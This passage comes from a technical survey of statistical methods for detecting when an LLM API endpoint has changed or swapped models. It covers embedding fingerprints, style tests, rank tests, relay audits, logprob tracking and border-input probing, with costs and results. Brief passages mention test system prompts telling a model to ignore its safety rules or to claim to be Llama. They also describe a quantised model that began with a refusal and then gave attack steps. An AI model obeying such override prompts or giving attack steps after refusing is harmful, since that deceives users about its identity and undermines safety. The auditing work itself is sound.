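where $X$ and $X'$ are embedded responses from the old sample and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the new one. If "14 days" and "30 days" lie one unit apart, the eight boots answers give $2 \times 0.75 - 0 - 0.5 = 1$, the same value as before, because here distance is simply the opposite of matching. Under mild conditions the energy distance is zero only if the two distributions of vectors are the same. It can therefore pick up a change in the spread of answers that leaves their average where it was, which the data kernel perspective space cannot. It will still miss any difference that the embedding model removes.

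In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe Stability Monitor, a service they built on this statistic. Every few hours, it sends an endpoint a fixed set of prompts, several times each, totaling 800 requests of a few tokens apiece. The embedded answers make up one "fingerprint". For each prompt, the service computes the energy distance from a baseline fingerprint. It adds up these distances and gets a p-value by reshuffling answers within each prompt. It then combines the p-values from successive fingerprints using e-values, a way of accumulating evidence over time. When the accumulated evidence passes a threshold, the service records a change and takes the latest fingerprint as its new baseline.

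To check the method, the researchers hosted models themselves, took a fingerprint every hour and changed one thing at a time. They tested five types of change:

- the model family, such as Qwen to Llama
- the version, such as Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B
- the serving software, from vLLM to Transformers
- the precision of the weights, such as 16-bit to 8-bit for Qwen2.5-14B
- the temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6

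The monitor flagged every change on the next fingerprint except the temperature change, which took 18 fingerprints. That is 18 hours and 14,400 requests at the hourly rate, and it would take days at the normal rate. The delay isn't surprising, because lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 has little effect on the output. If the model chose between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% at 0.7, the probabilities would be about 93% and 7% at 0.6.

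Stability Monitor detected 8-bit weights immediately, which looks better than the Hamming test's results, but the two studies used different models, and Stability Monitor used more than three times as many responses. Leshin and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, though they saw one alarm per change and none while a model stayed the same. Their paper doesn't state the number of prompts, the embedding model or the cost in dollars.

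They also compared providers of the same model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. Over two days in November 2025, each provider's fingerprints were closer to one another than to any other provider's, so a single fingerprint was enough to identify which of these providers had produced it. During that month, the endpoint run by Moonshot, which made the model, showed no changes. At another provider, DeepInfra, nearly every fingerprint set off an alarm. DeepInfra may have been updating its endpoint constantly, or requests may have kept reaching differently configured machines. The researchers accept that such randomness makes it hard to distinguish a change from an endpoint that is always somewhat unstable. In December, another provider, Parasail, confirmed that a hardware switch had caused an alarm.

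### Word counts and other features of style

The cheapest statistics to compute describe the style of a text and ignore its meaning. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, measured features such as word count, the variety of vocabulary and how positive the wording is. For each feature they applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the statistic

$$D = \max_v \lvert F_{\text{old}}(v) - F_{\text{new}}(v)\rvert$$

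where $F(v)$ is the share of texts whose feature value is at most $v$. If 30% of the old replies have 40 words or fewer, and 50% of the new ones do, the gap at 40 words is 0.2. $D$ is the largest such gap at any length.

Testing more features makes it more likely that at least one will have a low p-value by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the 0.05 limit by the number of tests, so with 10 features, each one needs a p-value below 0.005 to count as significant.

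The researchers asked five OpenAI models for fictional reviews, news stories and tweets on set topics, and collected 22,000 texts from each. They then mixed texts from an older model and its successor to imitate an update that arrives while an observer is still collecting responses. Word count was the best single feature for telling the mixtures apart. With 11,000 texts per side, it almost always distinguished two mixtures whose shares of the newer model differed by three percentage points. With 22,000, it usually detected a two-point difference but never a one-point difference. Using all the features with the Bonferroni correction worked nearly as well, and the observer doesn't have to guess the best feature in advance.

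These samples are large, with the 22,000 texts from each model totaling between 1.8 and 6.2 million tokens. OpenAI has since retired four of the five models, so it is unclear how well the same features separate current ones.

Smaller samples were enough to detect an edit to the system prompt. Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 book reviews under each of three system prompts. One was the original, and the other two added a sentence calling the model either the "darkest and saddest" or the "brightest and happiest" ever, with an instruction to ignore that sentence. The test on positive wording separated all three sets. But the average score fell from 0.58 to 0.42 with the sad sentence and to 0.48 with the happy one, so an observer guessing the edit from the direction of the shift would have got the happy one wrong.

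Style features also miss many errors that matter to customers. "You have 14 days" and "You have 30 days" have the same number of words and the same tone.

### Testing against a trusted copy

Comparing an endpoint's responses with a baseline of earlier ones can show that the endpoint has changed since then, but not whether it ever served the model that the provider advertised. An auditor can check that only with responses from a copy known to be genuine, which Gao and colleagues had for Llama.

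A local copy also allows a different kind of test, because the auditor can read its token probabilities. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt to the API once and to the local copy 100 times. They give every response a score that measures how surprising it is to the local model. For each token, they find its place in the local model's list of likely next tokens, take the logarithm of that place, and average over the response. They then rank the API's response among the local ones:

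$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\Big(\#\{j: s_{ij} < s_i\} + U_i\,\#\{j: s_{ij} = s_i\}\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of the API's response to prompt $i$, $s_{ij}$ is the score of the $j$th of $m$ local responses, and $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the API's response scores higher than 37 of the 100 local responses and ties with none, then $r_i = 0.37$.

If both are the same model, $r_i$ is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With a different model the ranks may bunch up, for example near 1 if the API keeps choosing tokens that the local copy finds unlikely. The Cramér–von Mises test measures the bunching by sorting the $n$ ranks and comparing the $i$th smallest, written $r_{(i)}$, with the evenly spaced value $q_i = (i - 0.5)/n$:

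$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_{(i)} - q_i\big)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

A large $W$ means that the ranks are far from evenly spread.

Zhu and colleagues gave the rank test and the Hamming test 100 API queries each. They considered a provider that sends only some queries to a substitute model, and averaged each test's power over every possible share of substituted queries, from none to all. A useless test would score about 0.05. Against 4-bit versions, the rank test scored 0.39 and the Hamming test 0.21 for Gemma-2 9B, 0.64 and 0.63 for Llama-3.2 3B, and 0.59 and 0.50 for Mistral 7B. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit versions of Gemma or Mistral. Both were good at detecting a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules, with scores between 0.75 and 0.90.

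On live services, the two tests disagreed about only one endpoint, Mistral 7B at Hugging Face. The Hamming test always flagged it, while the rank test rarely did. The cause was a missing space at the start of each reply. Restoring the space reduced the Hamming test's rejection rate from 100% to 21%.

Sending each prompt only once, and taking the prompts from real conversations, makes the audit look like ordinary traffic. This matters because a dishonest provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, as Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. Zhu and colleagues haven't tested their method against a provider who knows exactly how it works.

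Cai and colleagues also tried simpler ways to detect a substituted model. They trained classifiers on 10,000 texts from each version of a model to tell the original from its 8-bit quantised copies, but accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Similar classifiers had reached about 98% in earlier work on telling different models apart, so a classifier that can do that can't be assumed to detect quantisation. When asked what they were, models gave their family and developer but hardly ever their size or precision. Their answers about family also became much less reliable when a system prompt told them to claim to be Llama.

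The Hamming test also did badly in their experiments with quantised smaller models, where its power was below 20% and usually near 5%. This agrees with the low figures Gao and colleagues found for 8-bit Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B, but not with the 79% they found for Llama-3 8B. A test that works on one model may fail on another of the same size, so an auditor should measure the test's power on the model being audited before treating a pass as reassuring.

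### Closed models and relay services

Outsiders cannot run a trusted copy of a closed model such as Claude or GPT, because the company does not release the weights. This rules out the rank test, which needs the copy's token probabilities. The best available reference is usually the company's own API, but comparing against it can only show whether a reseller is serving the same model.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the Hamming test in this way to three unofficial services, which it calls shadow APIs. At one of them, the answers sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones on both a mathematics and a science benchmark. According to the paper, passing the test would not have certified a service as faithful, since the test covers only the sampled questions.

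Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, designed a cheaper test for relays, which are services that forward queries to many companies' models. It uses five prompts that ask for a choice from a short list, such as a letter, a number or a colour. Models have different habits when picking "at random", so the frequencies help to tell them apart. The auditor collects 1,000 answers per prompt from the official API, stores them, and later collects 50 per prompt from the relay. Malformed answers count as a category of their own. For each prompt the auditor computes Pearson's chi-squared statistic:

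$$\chi^2 = \sum_{e}\sum_{z} \frac{(n_{e,z} - \mu_{e,z})^2}{\mu_{e,z}}$$

$n_{e,z}$ is the number of times that endpoint $e$ (official or relay) gave answer $z$, and $\mu_{e,z}$ is the number to expect if both endpoints had the same frequencies. Each prompt yields a p-value $p_j$, and the Cauchy combination test merges the $J$ p-values through

$$T_C = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\tan\!\big[\pi(\tfrac{1}{2} - p_j)\big], \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan T_C$$

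The tangent grows very quickly as $p_j$ approaches zero, so one prompt with a very small p-value can outweigh several uninformative ones. If one p-value is 0.0001 and the other four are 0.5, the combined value is about 0.0005.

The researchers tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 recent models for another, and on average the test distinguished every substitution from honest service. The hardest to detect was Tencent's hy3 in place of GLM-5.3, with a mean p-value of about 0.005. For the four models in their cost analysis, an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, plus 6 to 96 cents for the stored reference.

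An auditor can use the same frequencies to estimate which substitute a relay is using. If the relay sends a share $\lambda$ of queries to substitute $s$, the probability of answer $z$ is $(1-\lambda)\,\theta_0(z) + \lambda\,\theta_s(z)$, where $\theta_0$ and $\theta_s$ are the answer frequencies of the advertised model and the substitute. The auditor looks for the $s$ and $\lambda$ that make the observed counts most likely. In simulations where the relay used one substitute for every query, the auditor identified it 99.9% of the time from 10 answers per prompt. With an even mixture and 50 answers per prompt, the typical error in $\lambda$ was about 0.06. These are best-case figures, because the simulated answers came from the same stored frequencies that the auditor used, and the true substitute was always on the list of candidates.

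The tests in this section need quite different things from an auditor:

| Test | Compares the API with | Queries to the API | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming MMD | Earlier responses or a trusted source | About 250 | Same sampling settings and text format |
| Stability Monitor | Earlier responses | 800 per fingerprint | The same embedding model throughout |
| Style features | Earlier responses | 3,000 to 22,000 | A change that affects style |
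| Rank-based uniformity | A trusted local copy | 100 | The copy's token probabilities |
| Relay test | Usually the official API | 250 | 5,000 stored responses and matching settings |

The relay test is sensitive to mismatched settings. Miao and colleagues altered the configuration of four models without changing the models themselves, trying 26 alterations on GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's Flash model and 13 of these on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. DeepSeek's model passed at most 1% after moderate ones, such as a request to answer in lower case, and GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after large ones. The researchers wanted a test that tolerates harmless configuration changes, but their results show that this one often doesn't. A relay that adds its own system prompt to the genuine model could fail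 as clearly as one that sells a cheaper model under a false name.

The stored reference can also go out of date. If the company updates its model after the auditor collects the 5,000 responses, an honest relay will pass on the new version and may fail the audit. The auditor can guard against this by querying the official API again on the same day as the relay. If the official responses have also changed, the relay may still be honest.

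## Detecting small changes from a single token

An audit of 250 or 800 requests is cheap to run once, but expensive to repeat every hour on hundreds of endpoints. DailyBench, which ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites this case and proposes a check that costs cents per year. The method, logprob tracking, uses a single token of output per request, but it needs grey-box access to get the log probabilities returned with that token.

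### Averaging the first token's log probabilities

The observer sends the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. The API also returns the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens, between 5 and 20 of them depending on the provider. The observer records these log probabilities and repeats the request.

The numbers vary even between identical requests, because rounding depends on the chip and on which queries the server processes together. When the researchers sent "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025, each token's log probability kept moving around a steady average. The observer therefore has to compare averages over many responses:

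$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\bar a_i^{\text{old}} - \bar a_i^{\text{new}}\big|$$

Here $\bar a_i$ is the average log probability of token $i$, and $n$ is the number of different tokens that appear in either batch. If a token is missing from one response's list, the method gives it the lowest value in that list, since its true value can't be higher. A permutation test then gives the p-value, as in the boots example.

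Suppose our shop's assistant starts its reply to "x" with either "Hello" or "Sorry". Last week the average log probabilities were −0.50 and −1.20, and this week they are −0.62 and −1.04. Then $S = (0.12 + 0.16)/2 = 0.14$. If the values normally vary by only about 0.02, ten responses from each week are plenty to detect this change. The probability of "Hello" has fallen from about 61% to 54%. An observer who sees only the text would need about 800 replies from each week to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

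A meaningless prompt such as "x" can reveal fine-tuning on an unrelated topic. Fine-tuning and quantisation usually alter weights throughout the model, so they slightly affect almost everything it produces.

### The TinyChange benchmark

A test that detects a swap between model families may still miss a light round of fine-tuning. To measure how small a change each method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that takes a model and makes 58 altered copies of it. Some copies are almost identical to the original and others are badly damaged. The benchmark uses these alterations:

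- fine-tuning all the weights, for between 1 and 512 steps of one conversation each
- fine-tuning with LoRA, a cheaper technique that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone, for the same range of steps
- pruning, which removes a share of the weights, from about one in a thousand to all of them
- adding random noise to every weight

The researchers fine-tuned the models on real users' conversations with GPT-4 because these resemble what such models already produce, which makes the change harder to detect. They had 290 altered copies of five models with up to 8 billion parameters. They also mixed the probes with other people's queries on the same server to reproduce the noise of a busy API.

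They compared logprob tracking with Gao and colleagues' Hamming test and a test that tracks accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark. Each test used 10 responses per prompt from the original and 10 from the other copy. They scored the methods by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. AUC equals the chance that a test on a changed model gives a higher statistic than a test on an unchanged one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

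| Method | Output per round of queries | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly rounds for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 1 token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | About 500 tokens | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Hamming test | About 1,000 tokens | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

Logprob tracking was clearly better than the Hamming test overall. Its interval overlaps with that of the algebra questions, so the overall scores don't establish that it detects changes better than the questions do, but it costs over 2,000 times less. The gap is clearer for specific changes. Logprob tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 when pruning removed one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions reached it only at one in 16 and the Hamming test at one in two. Logprob tracking could also detect a single step of full fine-tuning.

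Longer prompts would have helped very little. The researchers tried 16 prompts, and the longest, at 33 tokens, improved the AUC by only about 0.01 over the prompt "x".

LoRA fine-tuning was hard for all three methods to detect because it moved the weights much less than full fine-tuning did. In one small Qwen model, 256 steps of LoRA moved them about as far as a single step of full fine-tuning. For a customer worried about fine-tuning, the number of training steps alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a monitor will detect it.

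The costs assume one round of queries an hour at the GPT-4.1 prices that the researchers used. For logprob tracking, a round is one request, so at $0.14 a year, a test with ten new responses has to pool ten hours of data. Collecting ten new responses every hour would cost about $1.40 a year, which is still very little.

The TinyChange benchmark includes only changes to a model's weights. It doesn't include edited system prompts, refreshed document indexes or changed filters, so a high score doesn't show how well a method would detect those.

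### Four months of hourly queries

Chauvin and colleagues then tried the method on live services. They sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months, and collected over 1.7 million responses. For each endpoint, they compared each run of 24 responses with the next. They reported a change when $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average.

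This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints run by seven providers. The overall rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 a year, while the 19 OpenAI endpoints had no changes in almost seven endpoint-years of observation. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability, but these models also made up most of the sample.

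The rule was much less sensitive than the laboratory test. It required an average shift in $S$ of at least 1.0 in log probability, which multiplies or divides a token's probability by about 2.7. A single step of fine-tuning would probably produce a much smaller shift. The survey therefore counted only large shifts, and smaller changes may have been more common.

Nobody confirmed any of the 37. The researchers wrote to four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. In one case on the provider Chutes, the returned tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. The researchers think this was a superficial change to the tokeniser.

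The main obstacle to wider use is limited access to log probabilities. OpenRouter, a gateway to the models of more than 60 providers, listed 813 endpoints when the researchers checked. Of the 710 that answered a test query, only 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. A provider can also block one-token requests by setting a minimum output length.

### Prompts on which two tokens tie

For the other 77%, the observer has only text, and a single word contains much less information than a list of probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) make up for this by finding border inputs, prompts on which a model's top two tokens are tied or nearly tied, and sending them at the lowest possible temperature. They call the method B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking).

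A low temperature makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose two tokens have exactly equal scores, and an update raises one of them by 0.01. At temperature 1, the probabilities go from 50% each to 50.25% and 49.75%, a difference that would take a huge number of answers to detect. At temperature 0.001, the formula for turning scores into probabilities divides the gap by 0.001, so the favoured token's probability rises from 50% to more than 99.99%, and a few answers are enough to detect the change.

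The paper makes this precise with a signal-to-noise ratio. Let $h$ be the direction in which an update moves the model's weights, and let $J_z$ be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each token's score $z_i$. At temperature $T$, with token probabilities $\mathbf{p}$,

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h) = \frac{1}{T^2}\,h^\top J_z^\top\,\Sigma(\mathbf{p})\,J_z\,h, \qquad \Sigma(\mathbf{p}) = \mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{p}) - \mathbf{p}\mathbf{p}^\top$$

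The formula is simpler than it looks. Write $d_i$ for the rate at which the update moves token $i$'s score, which is the $i$th entry of $J_z h$. Then

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h) = \frac{1}{T^2}\Big[\sum_i p_i d_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i d_i\Big)^2\Big]$$

The part in square brackets is the variance of $d_i$ when token $i$ comes up with probability $p_i$. It is large if the update changes the scores of likely tokens by different amounts, and zero if it changes every score by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

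This ratio determines how well any test can do. For a small update of size $\varepsilon$ and $n$ independent answers, the best possible test with a 5% false-alarm rate misses the change with probability of about

$$\Phi\big(1.645 - \varepsilon\sqrt{n}\;\mathrm{SNR}(h)\big)$$

where $\Phi(v)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $v$. If $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}\,\mathrm{SNR}$ is near zero, the test misses 95% of changes, and if it is 3.3, the test misses 5%. Doubling the ratio lets the observer use a quarter as many answers.

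As the temperature falls to zero, the paper proves that the ratio goes to one of two extremes:

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h) \to \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if one token has the top score} \\ \infty & \text{if two or more tokens tie for it} \end{cases}$$

With two tied tokens, each has probability one half, and the formula becomes $(d_1 - d_2)^2/4T^2$, which grows without limit as $T$ shrinks. If one token leads by a gap $\Delta$, the others' probabilities shrink like $e^{-\Delta/T}$, much faster than $1/T^2$ grows, so the signal vanishes. The signal at a tie doesn't grow if the update moves all the tied scores by exactly the same amount, but almost no direction $h$ does this.

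In theory, exact ties between real-valued scores should almost never happen. The researchers found many prompts that behaved like ties, which they attributed to the limited precision of computer arithmetic and the noise of a busy server, so a real border input may not match the theory exactly. If server noise decides which token wins, the split may not be even, and heavier traffic could conceivably shift it without any update. The paper also reports that many endpoints behave differently at a temperature of exactly zero than at temperatures just above it, perhaps because providers hard-code that setting.

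### Three answers to each of five prompts

The observer searches for border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keeps any prompt that gets more than one answer. Three is the most efficient number of tries unless more than three-quarters of all prompts are border inputs. The observer then collects 50 answers to each chosen prompt as a baseline. Every later check needs only a few new answers.

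The simplest way to compare new answers with the baseline is to raise an alarm if either contains a token that the other lacks. Suppose an unchanged model is evenly split between "Yes" and "Sure" on one prompt. The 50 stored answers will almost certainly include both words. Three new answers will all be the same word with probability

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 0.25$$

So this rule gives a false alarm on a quarter of checks. If a single mismatch triggers an alarm, adding prompts raises the false alarm rate, which reaches $1 - 0.75^5$, or 76%, with five prompts.

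Pooling the prompts solves this problem. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new frequencies of each token, and averaged it over the prompts. If the baseline is split evenly, three identical answers are at a distance of 0.5 from it, and a split of two to one is at a distance of about 0.17. For an unchanged system with five such prompts, chance gives:

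| Prompts whose three answers are all the same | Average distance | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 23.7% |
| 1 | 0.23 | 39.6% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 26.4% |
| 3 | 0.37 | 8.8% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.1% |

An update that breaks every tie will give an average of at least 0.5, and more if it introduces words that the baseline doesn't contain. An unchanged system reaches 0.5 only about once in a thousand checks, but that still means eight or nine false alarms a year for an endpoint checked every hour. The calculation assumes that the 15 answers are independent, which may not hold if the requests all reach the same server within a second.

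Chauvin and colleagues chose five prompts with three answers each after trying many combinations. For a fixed number of requests, using more prompts worked better than repeating one. For example, five prompts with 10 answers each did better than one prompt with 50.

B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9, at a cost of $2.2 a year, on a larger version of TinyChange with nine models and some even smaller changes. Its AUC for a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87. At about the same price, the next-best text-only method, the Hamming test at temperature zero, scored 0.61. Raising that score to 0.88 cost $67 a year, about 30 times as much. Logprob tracking still did somewhat better than B3IT.

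The $2.2 covers 15 requests an hour, while the $0.14 for logprob tracking covers one, so the price per request is almost the same.

### Border inputs on live services

The researchers searched for border inputs on 131 OpenRouter endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. Using up to 2,000 one-token prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 78% of the endpoints. Only 69% had the five that the method normally uses. The survey left out free endpoints and those that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so it covered few of the most expensive models.

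Reasoning models were harder to monitor. The researchers could turn reasoning off for some, but for others they had to pay for some reasoning and look at its first token. Two endpoints hid the reasoning, so the method had no first token to compare.

The monitoring trial came before this survey and used a different set of endpoints. Of 93 candidate endpoints, 53 had at least one border input, and the researchers checked these 53 once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Random sampling alone is very unlikely to produce that pattern. Eight endpoints met the rule, and one provider, Together AI, confirmed in its changelog that it had redirected one of them to a different model.

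Eight changes in 53 endpoints over 23 days is a rate of about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the logprob survey. The higher rate is consistent with the logprob survey having counted only large shifts. It doesn't show that changes became more frequent, because eight is a small number and the two surveys covered different endpoints with different alarm rules.

### Sensitivity at the price of invariance

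Neither method fully meets the three demands people make of an architecture-independent metric: that it use only outputs, apply the same procedure to every system, and have the same meaning for each.

Logprob tracking uses only outputs if log probabilities count as outputs. It sends every endpoint the same input, the letter "x". But values of $S$ can't be compared directly across endpoints, because $S$ averages over about 5 tokens at one provider and 20 or more at another, and its normal variation differs between endpoints. This is partly why the field survey judged each endpoint against its own history.

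B3IT meets the first demand because it uses only text, but the prompts it selects are specific to each endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues measured how well these prompts carry over with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a prompt is a border input on one endpoint if it is one on another, divided by the odds if it isn't. A ratio of 1 means no connection. For endpoints serving different models the ratio was 1.07, so knowing one model's border inputs is almost no help in finding another's.

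For the same model at different providers, the odds ratio was 2.40, still quite low. If one prompt in a hundred is normally a border input, that ratio raises the chance to only about 2.4%. In the search for endpoints to monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had dozens of border inputs through Anthropic's own API and none through Amazon Bedrock, after nearly 15,000 requests. The ties evidently depend on how a provider runs a model as well as on the model itself. An observer therefore can't use one provider's border inputs to check whether another provider is serving the same model, though the Hamming and relay tests can check this.

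Distances measured with border inputs can't be compared across endpoints either. A distance of 0.5 means that a system has changed on the prompts where its output was easiest to change, and the cause could be a new model or a trivial adjustment. Border inputs also have to be replaced after every change. Once an update has broken the ties, each prompt has a single top token, and the theory predicts that the next small update will go undetected. Searching for new border inputs costs less than a cent per endpoint, but the distances before and after the search are on different scales.

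Leshin and colleagues make a similar objection to B3IT, and note that Stability Monitor can use the same prompts on any endpoint and keep using them after a change. However, it needs 800 requests per fingerprint, compared with 15 for B3IT. The five multiple-choice prompts of Miao and colleagues also work across models, and can be used with far fewer than the usual 250 requests. With 50 requests, their relay test made the right decision 97.8% of the time when the advertised model was DeepSeek's Flash, and 91.5% of the time when it was GLM-5.3. But the test was checking whether a relay had swapped one model for another, which is a much larger change than a step of fine-tuning.

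On TinyChange, the Hamming test, which uses the same Wikipedia extracts for every model, needed 30 times B3IT's budget to reach a similar score. Logprob tracking shows that a fixed prompt can be just as sensitive when the API also returns logprobs. An observer who sees only text and wants to detect tiny changes on a small budget has to use different prompts for different systems.

Like the tests on longer answers, both methods can detect that something has changed but not what. Because they look at a single token, they also miss changes that only affect later ones. For example, a provider might shorten replies at busy times by making the model more likely to stop early, which would leave the first token unchanged.

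An alarm also doesn't show whether the change matters. If our shop got one, the cause could be a new model that misquotes the returns policy, or new hardware that makes no difference to customers. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change, since even a harmless one can prevent a researcher from reproducing a result. They recommend logprob tracking as a cheap first check, used to decide when to run a more expensive one. For the shop, the more expensive check would be asking the assistant about boots again.

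## Separating lasting change from noise over time

An unchanged assistant can answer the boots question differently from one run to the next, even at temperature 0, where the lack of a random draw should make its answers identical. *Quantifying non‑deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) notes that outputs aren't always repeatable even with temperature 0 and a fixed seed, though users expect them to be.

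### Why answers vary at temperature 0

A model's scores come from adding up many numbers, and a computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. For example, a computer evaluates $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ as 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 when it is added to $10^{20}$, but it evaluates $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1.

In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He argues that a chip's many cores do not add their results in an unpredictable order when a language model runs, although this is a popular explanation for varying outputs. He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one chip and got exactly the same result each time.

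The real cause, according to He, is the number of queries the server processes together, known as the batch size. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, divide the work differently for different batch sizes. In a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum. In a small batch some cores would sit idle, so a kernel may split one sum among several cores and combine the parts, which changes the order of the additions. In He's terms, a kernel is batch-invariant if the batch size has no effect on its results, and most matrix multiplication software isn't. A customer cannot see how many other people are using the server, so the variation looks random to them.

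A provider's mix of chips and software versions adds to the variation. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) also points to custom kernels and reduced-precision arithmetic.

Horace He asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A single near-tie between tokens can change the rest of an answer, so long answers vary more than short ones. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. But in a speed test on a smaller model, these kernels took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26, which gives providers a reason not to use them.

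Because batch size follows traffic, ten probes sent within one minute may agree with one another more than probes spread over a week.

### How large the variation is

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, measured repeatability on three financial tasks: answering questions from company filings with retrieval, writing database queries, and summarising client communications. They tested five models at two temperatures, with 16 runs for each combination, or 480 in all. At temperature 0, the share of identical outputs was:

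| Model | Questions on filings | Database queries | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 13% | 13% | 13% |

Raising the temperature to 0.2 made little difference to the database queries and summaries, but consistency on the filings fell to between 13% and 88%.

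The researchers conclude that larger models are less consistent, and that banks should use small models where regulators require repeatable results. The evidence for this is weak. Five models are too few to separate the effect of size from the effect of how each one runs, and the much larger model that He tested became perfectly repeatable once he changed the kernels. Sixteen runs is also a small sample, so a perfect score is compatible with a true consistency rate as low as 81%. At temperature 0.2, Qwen's consistency on the filings was 56% with one request at a time, 94% with four and 56% with 16, which looks more like chance than an effect of load.

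A change of hardware or serving software can have larger effects. *DriftBench* (Vitale, 2026) collected 236,985 prompt-response pairs from five models under 105 configurations, using four types of chip, three serving frameworks and three levels of numerical precision. The flip rate is the share of prompts whose answer goes from correct to incorrect, or the reverse, when the configuration changes. At temperature 0, it was 16.74% for mathematics, 7.97% for safety prompts, 1.55% for long documents and 0.09% for code.

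In one case, moving Llama 3.1 8B to a newer chip and 8-bit arithmetic changed whether its answer was safe on 124 of 520 safety prompts, nearly one in four. Of these answers, 65 went from safe to unsafe and 59 from unsafe to safe, so the overall share of unsafe answers rose by only 1.15 percentage points. On one prompt, the model opened with almost the same refusal in both set-ups, but in the new one it went on to give five steps for an attack, which a check of only the first few words would have missed.

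At temperature 0.7, the flip rates were 5.6% for mathematics and 2.7% for safety. Vitale takes this as proof that the effect isn't limited to temperature 0. But, as with the disagreement rate, the figures support that conclusion only if they exclude flips that would occur between two runs of an unchanged configuration.

Vitale could predict the effect of an unfamiliar chip quite well from the other configurations ($R^2 = 0.91$, where 1 is a perfect prediction), but could not predict the effect of an unfamiliar serving framework well (0.48). An outside observer usually doesn't know which chip or framework is in use, and so has to measure the noise on the system being monitored.

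### The cost of testing every hour

A two-sample test accounts for noise in only one comparison. Suppose the shop tests its assistant every hour with fresh answers and a 5% false-alarm rate. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of a day without an alarm is $0.95^{24} \approx 0.29$, so the shop will have at least one false alarm on about 71% of such days.

The Bonferroni correction brings the daily figure back to 5%, which still means a false alarm about one day in 20. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% over a year of hourly tests, the shop would have to raise an alarm only for p-values below 0.000006. A permutation test with 1,000 random splits can't produce p-values that small. The correction also divides by the total number of tests, and there is no such total if the shop plans to monitor indefinitely.

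### Evidence as winnings

An e-process avoids this problem by keeping one running total of evidence instead of starting a new test every hour. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) describes the idea as a betting game. A bettor starts with wealth of 1 and, before each observation, bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The bets must be fair, meaning the bettor cannot expect to gain if the claim is true, so large wealth is evidence that the claim is false.

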